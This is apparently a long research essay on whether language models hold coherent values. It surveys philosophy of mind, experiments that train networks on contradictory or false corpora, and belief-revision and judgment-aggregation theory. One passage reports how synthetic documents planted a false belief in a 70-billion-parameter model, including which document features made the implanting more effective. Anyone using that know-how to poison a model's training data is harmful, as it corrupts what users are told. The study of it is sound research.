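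Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could give networks goals that belong to no persona. Developers substantially expanded post-training in 2025, but the researchers did not have the impression that personas became a worse guide to behaviour that year.

### Crediting values to whatever they best explain

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational in light of them (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025). This view is an alternative to comparing a model to a library. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the idea that models, like photocopiers or printing presses, transmit information but create no new content. They argue that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. But they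 think the idea has more trouble with cases in which a model refers to something new, and an interpretationist could explain those cases by crediting the model with beliefs and intentions. That would require suitable patterns in the model's behaviour as a whole, but not any particular internal state.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) apply interpretationism to characters such as the Assistant. They use Dennett's idea that a real pattern exists in data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every detail. On this view, a character has mental states if attributing mental states to it is part of the best way to predict what happens in the conversation.

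This test seems to attribute minds to too many things. Keeling and Street imagine two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire for order at court, but never from the activity of Roberta's neurons. Yet the Queen does not have a mind. Keeling and Street explain this by arguing that a description that attributes minds only to the two players predicts the game as well as one that also attributes minds to their characters. It also covers cases that the other description handles badly, such as when Callum breaks character to complain that Roberta has broken the rules.

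If the network were a player like Roberta, the Assistant would have no mind of its own either. Keeling and Street reply that the network has no unified psychology apart from its characters, citing how post-trained models produce file data outside a chat. They also deny that users only pretend the Assistant has a mind, as the castaway Chuck does with a volleyball called Wilson in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him and both tried to predict Wilson's behaviour in psychological terms, they would have no reason to agree, whereas two users of an assistant can check their predictions against what it writes. Keeling and Street conclude that the mind most plausibly belongs to the character, though they don't say whether the character is conscious.

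The coin-flip result is some evidence against this argument, because it might be easier to predict if the network, and not just the Assistant, had preferences. The argument also depends on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street assume for the sake of argument and which many philosophers reject. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids that dispute by saying that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it has real beliefs. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers admits that these states are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

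Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to the thread, a series of computing steps in which each step receives the record of the conversation so far. He chooses the thread because the model's parameters do nothing until hardware runs them, and a conversation may move to another machine or even another model partway through. Keeling and Street likewise hold that a character becomes an actual mind only in a particular conversation. Simon, a commenter on pauldfr's blog, suspects that talk of personas and role play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. He would assign beliefs and desires to separate agents, roughly one for each conversation.

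If every conversation has its own agent, then when an assistant excuses the nurse in one conversation and condemns her in another, two agents have disagreed and neither has contradicted itself. The third premise would then be false, but only because we could explain away any contradiction between conversations by counting another agent, much as Maurice could explain away any circle in his preferences by counting more outcomes. Counting more agents also doesn't help anyone predict how the Assistant will treat its next user.

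Interpretationists can avoid this result by applying their test more widely. Keeling and Street prefer two minds to four when assuming two predicts the game equally well. By the same reasoning, the values belong to one Assistant if a single set of values predicts its replies in a million conversations about as well as a million separate sets would, but not if the single set predicts them much worse. Coherence across conversations is then part of what makes the Assistant a single holder of values, so we cannot identify the holder first and check its coherence afterwards.

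The number of holders also becomes partly an empirical question. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have a fairly extensive core of quasi-beliefs, with gaps where their behaviour is unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require suitable internal representations as well as suitable behaviour. They argue that models have the representations, but they are more tentative about whether models' behaviour is stable enough to be explained by goals.

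### Whether the values ought to be coherent

A system may lack coherent values because its values conflict or because it has none. Hofweber and colleagues draw a similar distinction for beliefs. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks rules of rationality that apply to her, while a toaster is arational because those rules do not apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models are arational.

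Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on what makes a mental state a belief. A false belief is defective just because it is false. Someone who believes she is the head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if she isn't, but she could imagine being one without making a mistake. Pretraining selects a network's internal states only for how well they help to predict the corpus. Some of those states may represent the world, because this helps to predict text. But if a false and simpler picture predicted the text better, it would serve its purpose and so would not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the states are not beliefs and that the rule against contradictory beliefs doesn't apply to them.

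If a similar argument holds for values, the third premise is true of base models, but only because they have no values. A base model would be like a library that stocks both a hunter's memoir and an animal-rights pamphlet but has no view on hunting.

Rewarding truthful answers in post-training can change this for beliefs, and Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera, or a corpus chosen for its truth, might do the same. A corpus that happened to be true would not be enough, because a state's function depends on what it is for. They add that a model pretrained on an inconsistent corpus and then post-trained for truthfulness is subject to two conflicting standards. If it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be rational or succeeding in matching its corpus. To separate the two, researchers would have to train models from scratch on corpora whose inconsistency they control.

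Hofweber and colleagues argue only about beliefs and leave desires and intentions for later work. Their argument does not carry over directly to values, because a desire isn't defective when it fails to match the world. Someone who wants nobody to lie isn't mistaken if people lie. Two desires can also conflict, like the lawyer's two obligations, without either being a mistake.

One way to extend the argument is to treat moral judgements as beliefs about moral facts. If there are such facts, contradictory verdicts on the nurse's lie cannot both be right. But post-training would also have to select for true verdicts, and the people who rate replies cannot look up the answer. Hofweber and colleagues already worry that raters reward what they believe rather than what is true. Raters' beliefs about dates are usually reliable, but raters who disagree about the nurse's lie as Authors A and B do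 would reward opposite verdicts. The model would then learn from the raters' disagreement as well as from the disagreement in the corpus.

A more promising extension starts from action. Conflicting intentions cannot both succeed, much as contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that keeps undoing its own work will fail at them. This could give a model's goals the function of fitting together. But the pressure applies only where one act interferes with another. If an assistant tries both to keep a patient's secret and to reveal it, at least one attempt must fail. But it can excuse the nurse's lie to one user and condemn it to another without either reply interfering with the other.

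Developers can fill that gap by rewarding replies that agree with a single written standard, such as the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. If the standard is consistent and covers the case, at least one of two contradictory verdicts would then be a defect. Such training would make the model rational in what Hofweber and colleagues call the deflationary sense, which only means that a system does what it is supposed to do, as a working toaster does.

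## What a network learns from texts that disagree

The second premise of the case for "no" is that training makes a model reproduce its corpus, including the contradictions. This is hard to test on web text because nobody can count how often each claim occurs in it, so researchers have written small corpora with deliberate contradictions and trained networks on them. These experiments concern facts and arithmetic rather than values, but they help identify when training gives one side of a dispute more weight than its share of the text.

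### Correct solutions and random errors

For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov used a program to generate 5,000 school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution. A correct solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, while the wrong one has an error in the last step and ends with 2x + 11. The correct and wrong solutions have the same format and are equally common, and nothing labels the wrong ones. Krestnikov trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, from scratch on these texts, so no earlier training could have taught them which solutions were right.

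The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have written for that problem, an average of 12 per problem. A network that only copied frequencies would give probability 0.5 to the correct solution, 0.5 to the wrong solution in the corpus, and 0 to the rest. Its share would be 0.5, however many errors were possible. A share above 0.5 therefore means the network gives correct solutions more probability than their frequency alone would predict.

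The largest network in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored the 59.0% mentioned earlier when the errors were random. Three smaller ones scored between 18.6% and 44.1%, but this doesn't mean they favoured errors, because a network that is bad at algebra spreads probability over solutions that never occurred, which lowers its score. When Krestnikov trained the smallest network on a related corpus with no wrong solutions, it scored only 64.1%. On a second corpus, which does not pair correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, the preference for correct solutions appeared from 12 million parameters and again reached about 59% at 86 million.

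The preference also held when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, pure copying would give a share of 20%, but the network with 86 million parameters reached 36.1%.

### Why comparing pairs overstates the preference

Researchers more often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one and count how often the correct answer gets the higher probability. Suppose a network has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution then gets the higher probability in every comparison, although the network has only reproduced the share of solutions that are correct.

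Krestnikov calculated both measures for the same networks. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons. It held 77.6% of the probability against only the wrong solution that the corpus contained, and 59.0% against all possible wrong solutions. So the advantage over chance was 37 points in the pairwise comparisons but 9 points when all possible wrong solutions were counted.

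The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on such comparisons. When the corpus had two false rules instead of one, the correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons rose from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov took this as evidence that networks favour whichever system of answers has the shortest description. The later version reports that the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and withdraws the argument because the second rule had only split the wrong side's probability between two answers.

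Splitting probability among different wrong answers can still affect what a model writes. A program that always picks the most probable answer will choose a correct answer with 40% over ten wrong ones with 6% each, even though the wrong answers total 60%. Networks with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of new problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with a consistent false rule. Some of that gap may come from splitting rather than from a preference for the truth.

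### Errors that follow a rule

In the corpora with a consistent false rule, every wrong solution to a given type of problem makes the same mistake. One rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. Krestnikov found that networks of every size trained on these corpora showed no preference for correct solutions. At 86 million parameters, they favored the correct solution in 48.8% of problems. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which raises their probability, but the figure was still 49.3% among problems whose two solutions were equally long. Networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters favored the correct solution in 49.3% to 50.7% of problems.

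Krestnikov obtained a similar result by making consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Networks trained on a mixture of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs. Each paragraph had only one altered version, so splitting could not affect this comparison.

Predictability may explain why random and consistent errors affect a network differently. A network can't work out a random error from the problem, so it has to memorise each one. But once it has learned a false rule, it can compute the wrong answer to a new problem just as it computes the right one. The answer it favours can then depend on how often each appears in training. When solutions based on a false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the network gave the false solution the higher probability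 in 72% of pairs, and at four to one, in 90%. A network that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would do so in every pair at either ratio.

To vary predictability more directly, Krestnikov built further corpora in which the wrong answer to a multiplication was the true product plus an offset. In one of them, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed offsets to add. A network can learn this rule, which Krestnikov calls a selector.

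| How the corpus picks its error | Correct solution's share, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| By a selector the network can learn | 43.1% to 44.7% |

When the selector depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2% at the two sizes Krestnikov tested. The ordering suggests that predictable errors take probability away from the truth. Even with the easy selector, however, the correct solution was more probable than the wrong solution that the digit selected. In a direct comparison at 474 million parameters, it held 65% of the probability. The remaining wrong solutions, which used other offsets, pulled its overall share below 50%. Krestnikov's saved results can't show whether the network moved towards the false system or just became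 less sure of the correct answer.

Correct solutions did have a higher share than one consistent false rule, which added the same number to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. Their share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The rule was as simple as the others, so a network won't necessarily treat a false rule the same as the truth just because the rule is simple and consistent.

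Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. Training modestly reduced the weight of errors that had no pattern but usually reproduced errors that formed a system. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied text.

### What makes one source count for more

The mathematics corpora contain no information about who wrote each solution. Real documents come from newspapers, novels and forums, and a network can learn which of these sources agree more often with the rest of the corpus.

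For *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of them in different styles. A newspaper article might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, and a novel that she was born in Paris in 1803. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions and compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of each version. The model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability than the novel's in 63.9% of cases, and a higher probability than a social media version in 60.7%. Correctly spelled biographies were more probable than misspelled ones in 59.5% of cases, while newspapers and scientific reports were about equal.

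These comparisons are between pairs of answers, with one invented answer from each style, so neither side's probability was split among many. The model still favored the newspapers' answers when the test statements imitated a novel, so it was probably not just matching the style of the question.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal texts because these usually agree with other texts. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of the people, they added biographies with no named source, which supported the first group's version nine times as often as the second's. The model came to favour the first group's claims, even about people for whom the researchers had added nothing. It had no such preference when the added biographies supported both groups equally. The researchers also reversed the preference for newspapers over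 novels by making most of the added biographies agree with the novels.

Agreement with the majority can help a claim in two ways. It makes the claim more frequent, and it gives the source a good record, which also supports the source's claims that no other text confirms or disputes.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) separated a source's record of accuracy from its style in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, another early result, first reported in 2023. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and wrote statements saying which alias stood for whom. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which served as source names. One source was always right and the other always wrong. The model could learn this from separate question-and-answer texts. For instance, if a source said that "xyz" was Cleopatra,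 another text might confirm that xyz was a queen.

In a second stage of training, the model saw statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers to check them against. It later answered questions about these aliases more accurately when the statement came from the reliable source. The two strings meant nothing before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger in larger models.

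In a variant where the reliable source was right for 95% of aliases, even its false statements influenced the model's answers more than the other source's true ones did. But when asked directly who was behind an alias, the model did better with statements from a source it had never seen before than with statements from the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result, which does not fit a simple account based on trust.

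The main effect also has no settled explanation. During training, each text shifts the network's parameters in some direction. After the first stage, new statements from the reliable source shifted them in a direction closer to that of the matching questions and answers, so learning the statement would also improve the answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as inference to an explanation, because a source's reliability would explain why other texts confirm what it said.

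A related mechanism works even without named sources. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a very small transformer trained on texts that grouped true statements with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The network learned to represent the difference between truth and falsehood because recognising which kind of text it was processing helped it predict what came next. This is similar to how Andreas's network learned to represent its authors.

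### Consistency and credibility in a larger model

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) later tested the effect of credible names on a larger model. The study trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Rewriting the documents to attribute the claim to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference to how far the model accepted it. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

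Training worked better when the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with one detailed description of a world where it was true. Removing obvious signs that a machine had written them, such as an unfilled "[Name Here]", mattered much less. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to make the model repeat the claim, but a model trained on many different kinds of document was much more likely to use it in distantly related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's equipment budget.

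This does not necessarily contradict the early results. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their model thousands of examples in which the source's name predicted whether a statement was right. In the cake documents, every source said the same thing, so the names could not help the model choose between them. A famous name might still have helped where the documents contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, but it didn't. A source's reputation may therefore matter less than whether the corpus gives the network a reason to distinguish that source from others.

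The model adopted some of the false claims only partly. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its belief about physics was fragmented, in that both the new claim and the old knowledge were available and the task determined which one it used. The model was less likely to reject claims under this kind of scrutiny if they were more plausible to begin with.

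Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for such conflicts inside networks. They invented 2,000 people, gave half of them two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person went to university, and trained four small models on the biographies. A network processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any of them. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grew steadily more certain of its answer until about layer 40, whether or not it had been trained on the contradictions. The version trained on them then became less certain, as the rival answer gained probability. The other three models followed the same pattern.

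Pham and colleagues found no single mechanism that settled such conflicts, and they suggest that separate sets of components may store the competing facts. They could often change which answer the model gave by replacing one layer's output with the output from a model trained on only one version. In the Llama model, this worked for 62% of the invented conflicts but only 42% of conflicts about real facts. Components specific to one of the competing facts were also much more common in the invented cases. Experiments with invented contradictions may therefore make the two sides look more separate than they are in a model trained on ordinary text.

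### Storing the same content twice

A network may also fail to connect texts that agree. Howe and Wingate (2026) tested this in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* by giving networks the same kind of text in several codes. A network receives each token as a number, and each new code raises every number by 16,384, the size of the basic vocabulary. If "apple" is number 500 in the first code, it is 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. Documents in different codes therefore have no tokens in common, although the underlying language is identical. An efficient network would learn English once and use it for every code.

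The networks mostly learned the same knowledge separately for each code, which slowed training. With eight codes, a network of 42 million parameters needed about five times as much training to reach a given accuracy as with one. The separate copies also took up capacity, and predictions remained worse with more codes even after training on about 131 billion tokens, far more than is usual for networks of these sizes. Howe and Wingate found this pattern in six sizes of network, from about one million parameters to nearly a billion.

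A network can avoid these costs by storing the knowledge only once, but ordinary training from a random start did not find parameters that do this. When Howe and Wingate gave the matching tokens identical values at the start of training, the network learned as quickly with several codes as with one, even though the values were free to drift apart. They also took a network trained on a single code, copied its word values to create new codes, and recovered its old performance with 2% of the original training.

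Howe and Wingate added documents that gave the same passage in two codes, and the networks learned to translate almost perfectly. The separate copies still did not merge when there were only a few codes, but with eight they began to merge once there were enough translations, which in the largest network meant about half of all the training text. A network can therefore learn how two ways of speaking correspond and still fail to apply what it learned from one to the other.

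Something similar happened without artificial codes. A network with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people and recalled 83.8% of them when all its training texts were biographies. When the corpus presented the same facts as both biographies and question-answer pairs, the network recalled nearly all of them when answering questions, but only 18.8% when continuing a biography. Giving the two formats separate codes raised recall in biographies to 51.5%. The network had apparently used most of its limited capacity for the less ambiguous format.

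In Howe and Wingate's experiments, every code carried the same English and both formats carried the same facts, so they did not measure what happens when texts disagree. Their networks were also small, and they acknowledge that the problem may disappear in larger ones.

Evidence from a larger model suggests that progress towards a unified picture can be unsteady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. In one test they gave the model about a hundred unremarkable facts about a historical figure, written as his answers to questions about himself. For Hitler, these included the name of his dog. Then they asked the model for his name and further facts, such as the name of his doctor. After two trillion tokens of training, the 32-billion-parameter version identified Hitler about 90% of the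 time, but its accuracy on the further facts swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy to the next.

Wen and colleagues found the same instability in how the model judged truth. They showed it obvious truths and falsehoods with their correct labels, then asked it to label surprising truths and common misconceptions. Some copies labeled statements by whether they were true, and others by whether they sounded true. Scores on ordinary tests stayed stable, so general noise does not explain the swings. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses. If that is right, how well a base model connects its facts into one persona may depend partly on when its developers stop pretraining.

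### From arithmetic to values

None of these experiments trained a network on conflicting values, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs. The claims about values that follow are therefore inferences.

The distributive law, which gives 3(2x + 5) = 6x + 15, also gives the right answer to thousands of other problems, so each correct solution helps a network predict the others. Random errors follow no common rule. If moral disagreement were like this, with one side following a principle and the other making unrelated mistakes, training would favour the principled side more than its share of the corpus would suggest.

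But both sides of a moral dispute may have principles. Author A would excuse other lies that spare someone pain, and Author B would condemn them. A network that has learned both principles can predict what each author would say about a lie that neither has mentioned. The closest match among Krestnikov's corpora is the one with a consistent false rule, even if neither author's principle is false. With that corpus, the network usually gave each side about the weight it had in the corpus. So Premise 2 may be most accurate for sincere disagreements of principle, which are also the contradictions that threaten coherence most.

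The political stances that Ceron and colleagues measured fit this expectation. They compared three model families trained on corpora that did not overlap, so shared documents can't explain why each model's stances resembled those in its own training text. This is only a correlation, because nobody varied the stances in a corpus to see whether the model's stances would change with them.

Training might still settle some moral disputes indirectly. Facts about what hurts people are connected to many other facts, so a network might give more weight to the truth about the dying man's pain, and so to whichever verdict it supports, Author A's or Author C's. Like rewards for truthfulness, this would not settle the dispute between A and B. Opinions that follow no principle, such as careless remarks and insults written to annoy, might also lose some influence, much as random errors did.

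However, a network can learn a rule that isn't worth having. In Krestnikov's corpus, a digit determined the offset in each error. This link has no basis in arithmetic, yet correct solutions had a smaller share of the probability with those errors than with random ones. Similarly, a corpus might consistently condemn lies to neighbours and excuse lies to foreigners. A network could easily predict this pattern, and nothing in these results suggests that training would filter it out. Coherent values have to respond to morally relevant features, but pretraining rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the text.

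A source's record could also affect how a network learns values, because the record in these experiments was how well the source predicted other texts. A network could learn that a newspaper's moral opinions usually match those found elsewhere, and give them extra weight on new questions. On murder or cruelty, where most writers agree, this would strengthen the common view. On hunting, there may be no general majority to match. A hunting forum's opinions predict those of other hunting forums well and those of animal-rights forums badly, so the network would do better to learn which group a text belongs to than to rank one group above the other.

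Those forums also use different words, like the codes in Howe and Wingate's experiment, but their vocabularies overlap far more. Hunters write about "harvesting" a deer and activists write about killing it, but both may believe that nobody should let an animal suffer needlessly. If a network learned that belief separately from each group, training that strengthened it in one group's language might leave it unchanged in the other's. The network's values could then be fragmented even where the two groups agree.

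## Belief revision as a standard for resolving the conflict

Belief revision is the formal theory of how a consistent set of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it. It is a standard for judging how training handles conflicting opinions in the corpus. A person who notices that two of her opinions conflict can give one up, but pretraining gives a network no comparable reason to do so, since reproducing both lowers its loss.

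The dominant version comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms, including legal codes, rather than changes in beliefs.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences K that equals Cn(K), the set of all its logical consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as the sentences an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has thought of them.

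An agent can change K in three ways:

- **Expansion** adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, written K ÷ p, removes p and as many other sentences as it takes for the rest no longer to imply p.
- **Revision**, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Six basic postulates govern revision.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
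| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | She adds nothing that p and her old beliefs don't jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing she believes, she gives nothing up. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | She never ends up contradicting herself unless p is itself a contradiction. |
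| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

The usual way to construct a revision is the Levi identity, K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The agent first removes the negation of p from its beliefs K, so that p is consistent with what remains, and then adds p.

This leaves open which belief she should remove when removing any one of several would be enough. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment. One belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and she gives up the least entrenched first. For example, a law of nature usually outranks a single factual statement because it explains more.

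### Two ways to revise a view of the nurse's lie

Suppose an agent agrees with Author B that the nurse's lie spares someone pain (m) and is wrong (w). She then becomes convinced of the conditional B rejects: if the lie spares someone pain, it is not wrong.

The negation of that conditional is equivalent to "m and w". By the Levi identity, she first has to remove "m and w" from her beliefs, which means giving up m or w, because together they imply it. The standard postulates for entrenchment make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part, so she gives up that part. Then she adds the conditional and draws the consequences.

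If w is less entrenched, she keeps m and concludes from m and the conditional that the lie is not wrong, which is Author A's view. If m is less entrenched, she keeps w and concludes that the lie did not spare the man pain, which is Author C's view. In both cases she denies the belief she gave up rather than suspending judgement about it. If the two are equally entrenched, she may be left believing only that exactly one of them is true.

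Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, use an example of the same form to criticise AGM. The belief set doesn't record which belief is stronger, so two agents with identical belief sets can respond to the same information in opposite ways. This matters for predicting a model's behaviour from its stated values, because two models might give the same verdict on every test case and still disagree once a user presents them with a new moral argument.

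### Why a corpus is more like a committee

AGM describes one agent who starts out consistent and receives one piece of information at a time. Suppose such an agent reads a document by each of the three authors and accepts each in full. Every author has an opinion on all three sentences, so after each document she holds exactly that author's opinions, and she ends up agreeing with whichever author she read last.

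She can't pool the documents first and sort them out afterwards, either. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence in the language. Once the three authors' statements have gone into it, nothing remains to show what any of them thought. (Some logicians prefer to keep the contradiction and change the logic.)

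Research on belief merging starts from a situation closer to that of a corpus. Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider an agent who must build one coherent description of the world from equally reliable sources that conflict. Their postulates, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, include a fairness condition under which neither of two sources has priority over the other. Some merging methods also meet a majority condition, under which a view repeated enough times becomes the group's view.

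One such method looks for the consistent set of answers closest to all the sources. The distance between two sets is the number of questions on which they differ, and the set with the smallest total distance wins. For the three authors, the distances are as follows:

| Candidate | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author A's view | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Author B's view | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
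| Author C's view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The view nobody holds | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The method rules out only the view that nobody holds. But m and w together determine whether the conditional is true, so arguably only those two questions should count. In that case, Author B's view differs from each of the others on one question, for a total of 2, while A's and C's views each have a total of 3. The method therefore selects Author B's view, under which the lie is wrong.

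Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins objected to this way of measuring distance in 2012 because it can count one disagreement twice when the sentences are logically connected. Author A could answer that the conditional is the moral principle at stake and the verdict on this particular lie merely follows from it. So whoever decides which questions to count takes a side in the moral dispute.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, found a more general obstacle. In their example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three vote against giving up the pay rise. Yet two of the three employees accept each premise, and together the premises imply that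 they should give it up.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet a few modest conditions and always avoid such results. A later version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and List, has four conditions. The procedure must handle any combination of consistent opinions and produce a complete and consistent set of answers. It must respect unanimous opinions, and it must decide each question only from people's opinions on that question. When the questions are connected in certain ways, the only procedure that meets all four is to always copy the same person.

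A group can escape by dropping the last condition, independence. It can settle some questions by majority vote and deduce the rest from the results, but the outcome then depends on which questions it votes on first. If our three authors start with m and the conditional, both pass, so the lie is not wrong, as Author A thinks. If they start with m and w, the conditional is false, as B thinks. If they start with w and the conditional, m is false, as C thinks.

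The network in the first section meets the independence condition when it answers in fresh contexts, which is why its answers can conflict. Within one document it doesn't meet the condition, because its later answers depend on its earlier ones. The view it expresses therefore depends partly on which answers came first and what they happened to be.

### Coherent probabilities and contradictory answers

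A majority of the authors accepts each of the three sentences, although they can't all be true. But suppose the network gives each author's view a probability of one third:

P(m) = P(A) + P(B) = 2/3

P(w) = P(B) + P(C) = 2/3

P(if m then not w) = P(A) + P(C) = 2/3

P(all three) = 0

These probabilities are coherent. In every row of the truth table, at most two of the three sentences are true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If all three are equally probable, each can have a probability of at most two thirds.

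The contradiction appears only when someone collects the answers separately and then combines them. Answers sampled at random in fresh contexts conflict nearly half the time, as before. If the network always gives the most likely answer, it answers "yes" to all three and contradicts itself every time. Any post-training that pushes each answer towards the majority view would therefore make this conflict more frequent.

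A network that said "yes" only above 70% would avoid this conflict, but even higher thresholds allow conflicts among larger sets of beliefs. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a threshold of 95% leads to the conclusion that every ticket will lose. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, proved that, outside limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs satisfies four initially plausible requirements. The result follows directly from the theorem about combining people's judgements.

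A model trained on a contradictory corpus can therefore still have coherent probabilities, which qualifies the claim that incoherent training data should lead to incoherent beliefs. This coherence is rather limited, though, because the one third is the network's estimate of the probability that Author A wrote the text, not its confidence that A is right. An assistant advising a nurse still needs some way to get from these proportions to a recommendation.

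### How training differs from revision

The agent in AGM always accepts new information. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, explain this by assuming that she has good reason to trust it more than her old beliefs, and they add that this is not the right policy in every situation. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial, though she might after many. Pretraining resembles the scientist's behaviour more than the AGM agent's. One document changes the probabilities slightly, and it usually takes many documents before the network gives a claim a higher probability than a rival claim.

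Repetition also matters because it can strengthen a belief. The basic postulates imply that an agent's belief set stays the same when she hears something she already believes, but Friedman and Halpern think the strength of her beliefs still changes. Suppose she believes both m and w, but w more strongly. If she learns that they can't both be true, she gives up m. If someone had first reminded her of m, that might have strengthened it enough for her to give up w instead. Training a network on another document that affirms m raises the probability the network assigns to m, so training fits Friedman and Halpern's description better than the original theory.

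AGM revision and pretraining differ most in how they treat consistency. AGM guarantees it, whereas pretraining penalizes a network for mispredicting the next token, not for giving answers that contradict one another. Real agents can't fully meet AGM's standard either. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so a system with many beliefs can only approximate it. An occasional contradiction is therefore weak evidence that a model does nothing like revision.

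AGM revision is also meant to change an agent's beliefs no more than necessary, but the six basic postulates don't guarantee this. An agent who gave up every old belief whenever one of them conflicted with new information would satisfy all six, so she could accept the conditional about the nurse's lie and lose her belief that Paris is in France. Later theorists added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. Training has no such protection built in. Each step changes the parameters only slightly, but even a slight change can alter many of the model's answers or hardly any.

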